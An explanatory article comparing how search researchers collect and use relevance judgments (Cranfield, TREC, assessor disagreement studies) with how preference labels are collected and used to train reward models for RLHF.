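# What decades of search relevance assessment teach about collecting preference labels

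## How search judgments and preference labels are collected

A relevance judgment is a person's decision on whether a document answers a request for information. Researchers in information retrieval, the branch of computer science that deals with search, have collected these judgments since the 1950s to measure how well search systems work. A preference label is a newer but similar record of which of two language model responses to the same prompt a person marked as better. AI companies buy these labels in bulk and train language models on them, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Search researchers call the person who judges documents an assessor, while the person who labels model responses is usually called an annotator. The two jobs are similar, and search researchers have had far longer to measure the errors people make in them.

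### From Cranfield to TREC

People disagreed about relevance almost from the start. In 1953 two groups each indexed about 15,000 documents, ran the same test requests on their own systems, and judged for themselves which documents were relevant. Cleverdon (1991) recalled in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages* that when the groups met to compare results, they could not agree, and after two days they were still arguing about what the first request meant. Sanderson (2010) wrote in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* that one group had taken a more liberal view of relevance than the other.

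Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield, England, designed his first large test in reaction to that failure. His staff indexed 18,000 aeronautics papers under four rival schemes and gathered 1,200 questions, each based on one paper in the collection. A search succeeded if it found that paper, so nobody had to judge relevance. The four schemes succeeded on roughly 74 to 82 percent of the questions. Swanson, a professor at the University of Chicago, objected to using questions derived from the documents the systems had to find.

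For the second Cranfield test, in the 1960s, Cleverdon wrote to some 200 authors of recent research papers. He asked each to state the problem behind the paper as a question, and to rate the references in the paper from 1 to 5 for relevance to that question. Those references became the collection, 1,400 documents in all. Any of them might also answer some other author's question, so six students spent three months screening the documents against 279 questions. They sent whatever looked promising to the question's author, who gave the final judgment. (The finished collection has fewer questions: Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, counts 225.)

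Cleverdon could now compare 29 ways of indexing the same documents on equal terms and rank them. Methods that used single words from the documents, with at most word forms or synonyms merged, ranked highest, and elaborate schemes based on concepts ranked lowest, which hardly anyone had expected. The set-up outlasted the finding, and search researchers now call such a fixed set of documents, requests and relevance judgments a test collection.

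Checking every document against every question is feasible for 1,400 abstracts but not for a million news stories. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992, kept Cleverdon's design but dropped the complete check. TREC is now a set of separate tasks, or "tracks", as NIST's *Call for Participation* for 2026 shows. The ad hoc track, which ran for the first eight years, set the pattern for most later work.

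The cycle begins with the topic, a written statement of an information need. For the ad hoc track, NIST's own assessors wrote 50 topics a year. They ran a few searches on each candidate and discarded any that turned up too many or too few relevant documents. A topic has a short title, a one-sentence description and a longer narrative that defines what counts as relevant. Topic 200, for example, is about how foreign textile imports have affected the US textile industry. According to its narrative, the effect may be good or bad, and "textile industry" includes dyeing, spinning and research as well as finished goods.

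NIST then sends the topics and documents to research groups. Each group runs its search system and returns a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents per topic. NIST merges the top documents from each list, often the first 100, into a pool. Assessors read only the pool, and everything outside it counts as not relevant.

Where possible, the person who wrote the topic also judges its documents. The assessor sees them in order of identification number, which doesn't reveal how highly any system ranked them. Under the working rule on NIST's *Data* (2000) page, assessors imagine they are writing a report on the topic and judge a document relevant if they would use any information from it, even one sentence of a long document. The only record kept is a text file with one line per judgment. For example, the line "1 0 AP880216-0139 1" records that the assessor found that Associated Press story relevant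 to topic 1. Almost nobody uses the second field, which is 0 here.

Yes-or-no judgments hide the difference between a perfect document and a barely useful one, and later tracks went back to grades, which Cranfield had used. NIST used four grades for its 2019 Deep Learning track, with different meanings for documents and passages. According to NIST's *TREC 2019* page, a whole document with grade 1 is relevant, but a short passage with grade 1 is merely "related", meaning that it is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. Topics have changed too. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* that modern topics often lack a description or narrative, which leaves the assessor free to interpret the query. A single assessor still usually handles each topic, mainly because judging every document twice would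 double the cost.

Once the judgments exist, anyone can use them to score a new system without hiring an assessor, which Voorhees regards as an important feature of the method. Researchers can try many variants quickly, but one person's reading of a topic may also decide comparisons for many years.

### Turning judgments into a ranking of systems

A single judgment provides very little information about a search system, so evaluators combine many judgments into scores. These scores are based on two older measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant documents that the system retrieved. Average precision combines them for one topic. To calculate it, an evaluator goes down the ranked list and records the precision so far at each relevant document. Each relevant document that the system missed counts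 as zero, and the evaluator averages these values over all the relevant documents known for the topic.

Suppose a topic has four relevant documents, and a system puts three of them at ranks 1, 3 and 6 and misses the fourth. The four precisions are 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, and their mean, the average precision, is 0.54. The system's overall score, mean average precision, is the mean of average precision over all topics, usually 50.

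Average precision needs yes-or-no judgments. For grades, the usual score is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, start from two observations: a highly relevant document is worth more than a marginal one, and a document far down the list is worth less because the user may never reach it. Their score therefore adds up the grades, after dividing each grade by a number that grows slowly with rank:

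DCG = grade at rank 1 + sum, from rank 2 down, of (grade at rank i ÷ log₂ i)

This discount leaves a document at rank 1,024 with a tenth of its value. Dividing the discounted total by the total for the best possible ordering gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. In an example from Sanderson's survey, a system returns five documents with grades 2, 1, 2, 0, 1. Their discounted sum is 4.69, the ideal order 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 would give 5.13, and nDCG is therefore 0.91. The same documents in the order 1, 0, 2, 1, 2 score 0.71. A drawback of dividing by the ideal total is that a system can score a perfect 1 on a topic for which only mediocre documents exist.

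With a score for each system, a researcher can rank them. Often the next step is to ask whether some change, such as a different assessor, would have produced a different ranking, and for that the standard measure is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of systems. Count the pairs that stand in the same order in both rankings (C) and the pairs that stand in opposite order (D). For N systems,

tau = (C − D) ÷ (N(N − 1)/2)

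Five systems make ten pairs. If one set of judgments ranks them A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them A, B, D, C, E, the two rankings order nine pairs the same way and differ only on C and D, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Identical rankings give a tau of 1, and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

Search researchers often treat two rankings as equivalent when tau reaches 0.9, a convention that Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008) describe and criticise in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*. With 50 systems there are 1,225 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 leaves room for about 61 of them to change order. Tau weights all these changes equally, wherever they fall in the ranking. Yilmaz and colleagues re-ranked the systems from the eighth TREC with a pool that held only each system's top document for each topic. Tau against the official ranking was 0.733 over all systems but −0.378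 among the ten best, whose order was closer to reversed than to correct. A high tau is good evidence that judgments can separate strong systems from weak ones, but much weaker evidence that they can identify the best system.

### From preferences to a trained model

Developers use preference labels when they have no correct answer to check a response against. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. No test can establish which of two such poems is right, but a reader can pick the better one, which is much easier than writing a good one.

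The procedure starts with a prompt, such as the request for the poem. One or more language models then produce responses to it. A model generates words partly at random, so a single model will give different responses if a developer runs it twice. The annotator reads the responses side by side and chooses one.

Preference labels take several forms. Annotators for early versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, marked a point on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favour one response. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models, allowed ties. Some products ask only for a thumbs up or down on one response, and developers can look for signs of preference in ordinary behaviour such as clicks. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the comparisons to pairs with one "chosen" and one "rejected" response before training. This usually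 discards how strongly the annotator preferred one response.

Outsiders know much less about how preference labels are collected than about how TREC collects relevance judgments. NIST publishes its rule for relevance on a web page. Buyers and vendors of preference data agree on long instructions that they normally don't publish. OpenAI was an early exception when it released its instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 model. Very few public datasets of human preferences come with a full account of how they were collected. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer discards much of the first batches while the two sides are still settling what they want. In mathematics, a developer can label pairs without an annotator by matching a correct solution with an incorrect one.

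The pairs then train a reward model, which is usually itself a language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Nobody has told it what the number should be for any response. It has only the choices, and the link between choices and numbers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the Bradley-Terry model takes the probability that a person prefers A to be

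P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people choose A about 73 percent of the time. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B.

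The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score means little unless it is compared with another score for the same prompt. The formula also makes a strong assumption about people's preferences. If they prefer A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C 73 percent of the time, the scores in each pair differ by 1. A and C therefore differ by 2, which implies that people prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. Real annotators' preferences may not fit this pattern. Lambert notes that preferences drift during labelling, depend on how someone frames the comparison, and can be circular when the material is complex, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

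In the last step, the language model being trained, called the policy, generates responses to many prompts, and the reward model scores them in place of the annotator. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, the best known of these, trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, making each chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

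### Where the two procedures differ

An assessor who wrote the search topic knows what they were looking for, whereas an annotator labeling someone else's prompt has to guess what that person wanted. How the labels are used probably matters more. A wrong relevance judgment changes a system's score slightly, and averaging over 50 topics may make the error negligible. When preference labels are used to train a reward model, however, a policy trained against that model can learn to produce more of whatever it mistakenly scores highly. This contrast has exceptions. Chatbot Arena uses preferences to rank models, and Parry and colleagues worry that search developers have worked with one popular test collection for so long that their systems may now fit its assessors' particular opinions.

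| | Search test collection | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged | One document at a time, against a topic | Two or more responses to a prompt, against each other |
| Who wrote the request | Often the assessor; in some later tracks, users of a search engine | An annotator, a user of a chat product, or the team building the dataset |
| Labels per item | Usually one | Varies by project; often one |
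| Main use | Comparing systems | Training one system |
| Optimised against? | Indirectly, through years of reuse | Directly, during policy training |

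## Grading one item or choosing between two

TREC assessors usually grade each document on its own, while preference annotators usually choose between two responses. Search researchers have also tried pairwise choices, in which an assessor looks at two documents side by side and picks the one that answers the query better.

Grades show how good a document is, so an evaluator can tell a topic with twenty excellent documents from a topic with none. But they can't separate two documents with the same grade, and someone has to decide in advance how many grades to use and what each one means. Pairwise choices don't need these definitions and can pick up small differences, but they don't show whether either document is good.

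### Agreement and speed

Carterette, Bennett and colleagues ran what they believed was the first direct comparison of the two methods in *Here or There* (2008). They took 51 queries from Microsoft's search logs and collected the top five pages for each from Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's engine, which gave about 12 different pages per query. Six Microsoft employees experienced in judging web pages worked on three versions of the task. The first asked for a grade (Bad, Fair, Good, Excellent or Perfect), the second asked which of two pages was better, and the third added buttons for a definite preference to that choice. The pairwise versions had no option for a tie, but assessors could mark a page as Bad, which removed it from all later pairs.

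Agreement on grades was poor. When one assessor graded a page Good, a second assessor gave the same grade only 29 percent of the time and was more likely to choose Fair. To compare grading with direct choice on equal terms, Carterette and colleagues converted the grades into preferences for the higher-graded page, breaking ties with a coin flip. Two assessors agreed on about 66 percent of these preferences, compared with 76 percent when they chose between pages directly.

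The size of this gap depends on the coin flip. If assessors would have agreed on more than 80 percent of the pairs with equal grades, the converted grades would have scored higher. That seems unlikely, because pairs with equal grades are presumably the hardest to decide, and assessors agreed on only 76 percent of pairs overall.

Choices were also faster, with a median of 2.9 seconds against 6.3 for a grade. This was partly because the winner of each pair stayed on the screen for the next choice, so the assessor had already read one of the two pages. But even when a page was new, a choice took only 3.9 seconds.

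Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through a website, didn't show the same time saving. Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, gave them 12 TREC topics with 12 documents each. After reading, workers took 1.8 seconds to choose between two documents and 2.6 seconds to grade one. With reading included, they averaged 34 seconds per pair and 24 seconds per single document. An annotator who sees one pair per prompt also has to read both responses, so the times that include reading are probably the better guide to preference collection.

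### Differences within the top grade

Pairwise choices are most useful among the best documents, because many of them can share the top grade on a grading scale. In TREC's 2019 track on conversational search, assessors gave 55 passages the top grade for the question "What foods contain high levels of iron?" One passage listed nine kinds of food. Another was about broccolini and mentioned iron among several nutrients. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, point out that either could pass as a perfect answer on its own, but the difference is obvious when they are side by side. Yan, in a University of Waterloo thesis, adds that the problem grows as search improves, since evaluators struggle to tell systems apart once all of them return highly relevant results.

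Clarke and colleagues used the existing grades to discard weak passages, which left 2,673 candidates for 173 questions. Crowd workers compared each candidate with seven or eight others for the same question, and candidates that did not win a majority of their comparisons dropped out. Once nine or fewer remained for a question, workers compared every pair, and the five passages with the most wins became the ideal top five. This took 15,349 comparisons at about 25 cents each, which added roughly half as many judgments as the original grading had required.

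The researchers then scored each search system by how closely its ranking matched the ideal one. A system built on a neural language model had beaten a traditional system by 15 percent on nDCG over the top three results, a gap that could have been due to chance. On the new score, its lead was 97 percent and highly significant. The workers' added choices, rather than the new formula, seem to explain the improvement. With grades alone, 71.0 percent of system pairs differed significantly on the new score, about the same as the 71.7 percent on nDCG. When Clarke and colleagues added the workers' choices, the figure rose to 76.5 percent.

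Even so, people often disagreed about the single best passage. The researchers used a knockout tournament to pick their own winner for each question. Their pick matched the crowd's winner on only 36 percent of questions, but it was in the crowd's top five on 82 percent.

Assessors can also make fine distinctions without judging documents in pairs if they choose their own numbers, a method from psychology called magnitude estimation. In *On Crowdsourcing Relevance Magnitudes for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Maddalena, Mizzaro and colleagues told crowd workers to use any positive number and to give a document half the previous number if it seemed half as relevant. They collected more than 50,000 judgments on 4,269 documents. On average, the numbers ranked documents in the same order as expert grades, but people differed over how much better one document was than another. Using the numbers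 in place of grades also changed which search systems ranked highest.

Yang (2019), in *Improving the Reliability and Robustness of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, asked crowd workers to give a choice, an absolute judgment and a ratio for every pair. According to Clarke and colleagues, that line of work found that crowd preferences and dedicated assessors' judgments gave similar results when used to compare search systems.

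### The number of pairs

A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 12 documents make 66 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Hui and Berberich paid $9.36 to have their 144 documents graded and $62.10 to have workers choose between the two documents in each pair.

Sorting reduces the number of comparisons. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, picks one item and compares every other item with it, splitting the rest into a better and a worse group. It then repeats the process within each group. Nobody compares items across the two groups, so the total grows roughly as n log n instead of n².

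This shortcut relies on choices being transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Carterette and colleagues found that this held for 99 percent of triples when one assessor made all the choices. Hui and Berberich found that it held for 96 percent when they took majority votes among crowd workers, where different people might judge each pair. Neither figure comes from language model responses, and sorting would hide any circular preferences among those responses because it skips the comparisons that would reveal them.

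Individual choices can be wrong as well as circular. *Just Sort It!* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) proves favourable guarantees for Quicksort when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as partly random. In the paper's experiments, repeatedly sorting the items worked as well as methods of choosing pairs that need much more computation, and much better than choosing pairs at random.

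For 15 pages, sorting and the Bad button together cut the number of pairs to judge from 105 to about 40. Carterette and colleagues reduced it further, to about 15, by also skipping pairs that couldn't affect which search engine won. That is the same as the number of grades. They noted that someone who needs the judgments to train a ranking system may not want to stop so early. The same caution applies to preference data, which is collected for the labels themselves.

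### Ties

Allowing ties seems an easy way to reduce the number of preference judgments. *Low-Cost Preference Judgment via Ties* (Hui and Berberich, 2017) simulated Quicksort on TREC grades and found that it needed 773 percent more judgments than grading when assessors had to pick a winner, but only 43 percent more when they could declare a tie. The saving comes from assuming that documents tied with the same document are also tied with each other.

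In Hui and Berberich's crowdsourcing experiment, only 32 percent of triples with at least two ties were transitive. Small differences add up, so a worker may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, but still see one between A and C. Workers also had different ideas of how large a difference must be to count, and their agreement on which pairs were tied was barely better than chance. Hui and Berberich concluded that forced choices give better judgments.

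For training data, their figures can also support the opposite conclusion. When workers had to choose between two documents that TREC had graded differently, the majority picked the lower-graded one in about 19 percent of pairs. With a tie option, that fell to about 7 percent because many of the doubtful cases became ties. A developer can discard ties before training, but can't tell which forced choices are wrong.

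### Two good responses or two bad ones

More comparisons between the same two items can't recover how good either one is. Suppose the prompt asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, and annotators see these two pairs:

| Response A | Response B | Plausible grades out of 5 | Preference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 °C, or 212 °F | 100 °C | 5 and 4 | A preferred |
| 90 °C | 50 °C | 2 and 1 | A preferred |

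The grades show that both responses in the first pair are right and both in the second are wrong, but the two pairs have identical preference labels. If a reward model scores the first pair 3 and 2 and the second −2 and −3, the Bradley-Terry penalty is 0.31 for each pair. The penalties stay the same if the wrong answers get 3 and 2 and the right answers get −2 and −3. The reward model may still learn from other pairs to score correct answers higher, but these two labels don't require it.

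A third pair that sets a right answer against a wrong one would fix this for that one prompt. But annotators don't normally compare responses to different prompts, so the labels don't directly show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. This does little harm when a developer only wants the best of several responses to the same prompt, but it matters when the developer has to decide whether the best one is good enough to use.

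### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and preferences for the same pairs of responses. Annotators rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities on five-point scales. They then chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no tie, or indicated that neither response was valid. The team asked for three to five annotators per pair and averaged the three closest answers.

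The preferences closely followed the difference in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern among top-graded passages. The correlation probably overstates how well separate grading would predict preferences, because annotators saw both responses while rating them and chose between them straight afterwards.

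Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. A model trained to predict helpfulness ratings reached 93.0, while a Bradley-Terry model trained only on which response won reached 91.5.

They tried two ways of adding the strength of preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". With d as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, and σ as the Bradley-Terry formula that turns a difference into a probability, the penalties are:

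- plain: −log σ(d)
- margin: −log σ(d − m)
- scaled: −m × log σ(d)

For a "much better" pair with a score difference of 1, the plain penalty is 0.31, the margin penalty 2.13 and the scaled penalty 0.94. The margin version pushes the two scores at least m apart, while the scaled version has much the same effect as showing the pair to the model m times. The margin version scored 91.5 and the scaled version 92.7. Training the ratings model further on scaled preferences gave 93.7, so the two kinds of label seem to contain somewhat different information.

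These differences are small and come from one benchmark. RewardBench tests only whether a model can pick the better response, so it can't show how well the model scores the quality of a single response. Ratings have a clear advantage there. The ratings model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the original scale, so a developer can discard every response below a chosen level. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7 and have no fixed meaning.

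Ratings are a weaker substitute for preferences. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues converted ratings into pairs and got comparatively poor Bradley-Terry models. Some datasets are still built this way. According to Lambert, UltraFeedback pairs high-rated responses with low-rated ones.

### Search remedies in preference collection

Some preference labels already record how strongly an annotator prefers one response, as in HelpSteer2-Preference and the eight-point scale used for early Claude models. The search evidence suggests caution about strength labels from a single person. In the study by Carterette and colleagues, when one assessor marked a definite preference, the other assessor marked the same definite preference only about a fifth of the time. Wang and colleagues used several annotators per pair and removed the 10 percent of pairs with the widest disagreement before training.

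Banning ties is also less risky when several annotators judge each pair. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the averaged preference rounded to zero for 22 percent of pairs, typically because annotators leaned slightly in different directions, and the team left these pairs out of training. With one annotator per pair, each would have become an ordinary preference label. Developers who collect only one label per pair therefore have good reason to offer a tie option.

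The "neither response is valid" option resembles the Bad button but provides less comparison data. One click on Bad in a search experiment settles many pairs, because the page loses to every other page for that query. When an annotator sees only two responses and rejects both, there is nothing left to compare them with, and Wang and colleagues excluded those answers. A developer could instead keep them as low ratings for both responses. Models can be trained on absolute labels like these. Lambert describes Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which uses single thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes, although he says that alternatives to pairwise labels see little heavy use.

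Rating responses before comparing them saves no comparisons when each prompt has only two responses. With a dozen or more per prompt, a developer could follow Clarke and colleagues by rating every response and then asking for choices only among the best. This would concentrate the comparisons where ratings are least informative, but a reward model also needs examples of good responses beating bad ones, so the developer would have to include some of those pairs too.

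## Disagreement between assessors, and why search rankings survive it

Two people who judge the same documents for the same topic usually disagree about many of the relevant ones. Search researchers have mostly avoided the problem by giving each topic to one person. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, traces that habit to the failed 1953 comparison, in which the two groups still agreed on only 31 percent of relevant documents after trying to settle their differences. But a different assessor's judgments might have ranked a different search system first. A few researchers have tested this by asking new people to rejudge an existing collection.

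### Overlap and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of documents that two assessors judge the same way. It is misleading when most documents are irrelevant, as figures from the fourth TREC (TREC-4) show. The table scales the averages in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) to a pool of 1,000 documents, judged by the topic's author and one other assessor.

| | Second assessor: relevant | Second assessor: not relevant | Total |
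|---|---|---|---|
| Author: relevant | 42 | 40 | 82 |
| Author: not relevant | 48 | 870 | 918 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The two assessors agreed on 912 documents, or 91 percent. But they both rejected 870 of these, many of which were probably easy to reject.

Overlap leaves out the shared rejections. It is the number of documents both assessors call relevant divided by the number that either calls relevant:

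overlap = 42 ÷ (42 + 40 + 48) = 0.32

So when at least one of them thought a document relevant, the other agreed only about a third of the time.

Cohen's kappa keeps the shared rejections but subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If the second assessor had picked 90 documents at random, about 7 of them would have been among the author's 82 (82 × 90 ÷ 1,000). Both would have rejected about 835 (918 × 910 ÷ 1,000), so they would have agreed on about 843 documents by luck. Kappa divides the actual improvement over luck by the largest possible improvement:

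kappa = (912 − 843) ÷ (1,000 − 843) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, handles three or more assessors.

### Judging the same collections again

The earliest of the seven experiments that Saracevic found is Lesk and Salton (1968), *Relevance assessments and retrieval system evaluation*. Eight students or librarians wrote 48 queries and judged the relevance of 1,268 library and information science abstracts to their own queries. Each then judged the abstracts against six queries written by others. The two sets of judgments agreed on only 30 percent of relevant documents. Lesk and Salton scored three search methods using four sets of judgments: the query writers' judgments, the second judges' judgments, the documents that both accepted, and the documents that either accepted. The three methods ranked in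 the same order under all four.

Cleverdon found much the same with the Cranfield collection. Three new experts judged documents for 42 of the questions, and the rankings of 19 indexing methods based on their judgments had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the original ranking. In 1992 Burgin used a cystic fibrosis collection with 100 queries and four sets of judgments, from the queries' author, other researchers, postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. According to Saracevic, the sets agreed 40 percent of the time. Changing the judges did not noticeably affect average performance, but it made many differences on individual queries.

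These collections were small, and each experiment compared few methods. In *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, Harter (1996) called for rigorous tests of when differences between assessors affect results. Voorhees (1998) reported a much larger experiment with TREC data and published a journal version, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, in 2000.

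For TREC-4, two extra assessors re-judged a sample of each topic's pool, with up to 200 documents that the topic's author had judged relevant and up to 200 judged not relevant. NIST reports that 14 people took part. With three judges for each of 48 topics, a researcher can choose any one judge's opinions for each topic. This gives 3⁴⁸ possible sets of judgments, far too many to try, so Voorhees ranked 33 systems using each set in a sample. NIST's *Consistency* reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between the rankings. The 33 systems make 528 pairs, so two rankings disagreed on the order of about 16 pairs on average.

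The second experiment used TREC-6, where a team from the University of Waterloo had judged more than 13,000 documents while preparing its own entry. The team's judgments often differed from NIST's, but the relative performance of 74 systems was again stable.

Later publications quote several overlap figures for this work:

| Overlap | Collection | Judgments compared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 and 0.49 | TREC-4 | Author against each extra assessor, on the re-judged sample |
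| 0.30 and 0.35 | TREC-4 | The same pairs, estimated for the whole pool |
| 0.30 | TREC-4 | All three assessors, on the re-judged sample |
| 0.33 | TREC-6 | NIST against Waterloo |

The mean tau of 0.938 is for TREC-4. Parry and colleagues list an overlap of 0.36 and a tau of 0.890 for Voorhees but don't name the collection, so these figures shouldn't replace the TREC-4 ones.

The sample figures overstate agreement between assessors. On average, the sample included 91 percent of the documents the author had accepted but only 14 percent of those the author had rejected, so it missed most of the documents that only the second assessor would have accepted. Sampling the 1,000 documents in the earlier example in the same way would raise overlap from 0.32 to about 0.47 with no change in either assessor's judgments. The agreement behind Voorhees's result was probably closer to a third than to a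 half, which makes the stable rankings more impressive.

### A modern collection

Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment on 43 topics from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. The documents are short passages, the grades run from 0 to 3, and the topics are queries from Bing's logs with no description or narrative. Eight retrieval researchers acted as new assessors, two for each topic. They judged every passage originally graded 1 or higher, plus a sample of those graded 0. Each assessor made 1,125 judgments on average. They had the original grade definitions but could not see the original grades.

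Overlap with the original judgments was only 0.15, partly because two people now had to choose the same one of four grades. When Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant, overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48. Those figures may still not be comparable with Voorhees's, because they define overlap as matching judgments divided by all judgments, which seems to count documents that both people judged not relevant. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.17 and 0.28 on four grades and between 0.31 and 0.44 on two.

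The rankings still changed little. The mean tau was 0.897 when Parry and colleagues mixed old and new judgments, as Voorhees had done, and 0.879 when they used new judgments alone. Both are close to the customary threshold of 0.9.

Traditional systems that match words mostly kept their places in the rankings. The largest changes were among systems that use a large language model to rank passages, or that learned to imitate one (distillation). GPT-4o fell significantly when it reordered a traditional system's results, but was steadier when it started from a neural system's. RankZephyr, a smaller model distilled from larger ones, often rose.

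These changes are consistent with Parry and colleagues' worry that systems have adapted to the original assessors' opinions, but don't prove that they have. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o fell instead because models that rank a whole list at once are sensitive to the order of their input.

The new judgments also gave a rough ceiling for scores on this collection. Parry and colleagues treated the new assessors as a search system, ranking passages by average grade and scoring that ranking against the original judgments. It scored an nDCG of 0.81 over the first ten passages. RankZephyr and RankGPT, another system built on a language model, already scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scores well above 0.81 predicts the original assessor's opinions better than other experts can, and it may have learned that person's tastes rather than become more useful.

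The ceiling has a margin of about 0.05 either way and applies only to the top of the list. The first 100 results in the human ordering included 86 percent of the relevant passages, compared with less than 70 percent for the best systems.

### Why assessors disagree

When a query is short, assessors often have to decide what the searcher wanted. Parry and colleagues asked their assessors to write down the need they had imagined for each query. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", the first assessor imagined someone who wanted to know how a speech disorder might affect a brother or sister. The second imagined a medical reader who knew the terms and needed only the connection between the two conditions. The second assessor rejected nearly every passage. Agreement on this topic was close to chance, although both readings were reasonable.

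Assessors can agree on what the searcher needs but disagree on how much of it a document must contain. For a query about whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in Paris itself, both assessors wanted the distance or travel time to the city. But one gave some credit to passages about the cost of the journey, while the other required at least a statement of where the airport was. Their agreement was also close to chance.

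A written narrative should help with both problems, but there is limited evidence that it does. When Parry and colleagues gave assessors fixed narratives in a follow-up on three topics, agreement still varied greatly between topics. They concluded that an ambiguous query caused more trouble than the choice of narrative. TREC-4 and TREC-6 assessors also disagreed often, even though they had fuller topic statements.

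Some disagreement comes from assessors setting different thresholds for relevance. In 2002 Sormunen had nine master's students re-grade 5,271 documents from two later TRECs on a four-point scale. The students rejected 25 percent of the documents TREC's assessors had judged relevant and rated another 36 percent only marginally relevant. They accepted just 1 percent of those TREC's assessors had rejected. NIST's rule that one useful sentence makes a document relevant probably explains much of this pattern, because it admits many documents that a stricter reader would reject.

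Assessors also make mistakes. In *Studying Relevance Judging Behavior of Secondary Assessors*, Al Harbi (2016) asked people to think aloud while judging documents for topics that someone else had written. Some misunderstood the topic, lacked background knowledge, or were misled when keywords they expected were missing. A few reached the right answer for a wrong reason. People can also contradict their own earlier judgments, so two assessors would sometimes disagree even if they understood the topic the same way.

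An experiment by Webber and colleagues found that more detailed instructions did not reduce assessors' errors, according to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*. In a separate analysis of legal searches, Grossman and Cormack concluded that most errors were clear failures to follow the guidelines. However, their cases came from appeals, and participants had appealed only when they thought the mistake was beyond argument.

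Asking assessors how sure they are helps only with easier documents. Al Harbi found that when most people agreed about a document, confident judgments matched NIST's more often than doubtful ones did. On documents that divided people, accuracy was low whether or not the assessor felt confident. Most assessors felt confident most of the time, so a developer could not rely on low confidence to find disputed documents.

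Expertise seems to increase agreement. In a 1967 experiment, Rees and Schultz asked 153 people to judge 16 documents for a diabetes research project. Agreement was 40 to 44 percent among medical librarians, 50 percent among medical students and 56 to 58 percent among medical experts. Saracevic concludes more generally that experts agree more often and accept fewer documents, but warns that this is best treated as a hypothesis because the studies used such different methods.

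### Why the order of systems holds

The argument for trusting one assessor's judgments has three premises. First, evaluators average scores over many topics. Suppose system A scores 0.05 higher than system B in mean average precision, and changing the assessor typically moves the gap on a single topic by 0.15, in either direction. Over 50 independent topics, most of these movements cancel, so the average gap typically moves by only 0.15 ÷ √50, or about 0.02. If the movements are normally distributed, A still scores higher about 99 times in 100. With only seven topics, the average gap typically moves by about 0.06, and B scores higher about one time in five.

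This premise is well supported. Burgin found that averages were stable even though results on individual queries were not, and NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?* reports that rankings remained highly correlated with only 25 topics.

The second premise is that disagreements don't consistently favour particular systems. Averaging over topics cancels out random changes in scores, but not a change that favours the same system every time. If the new assessors' preferences helped B by 0.06 on every topic, B would win however many topics there were. A uniformly strict assessor is less of a problem, because strictness tends to lower every system's score.

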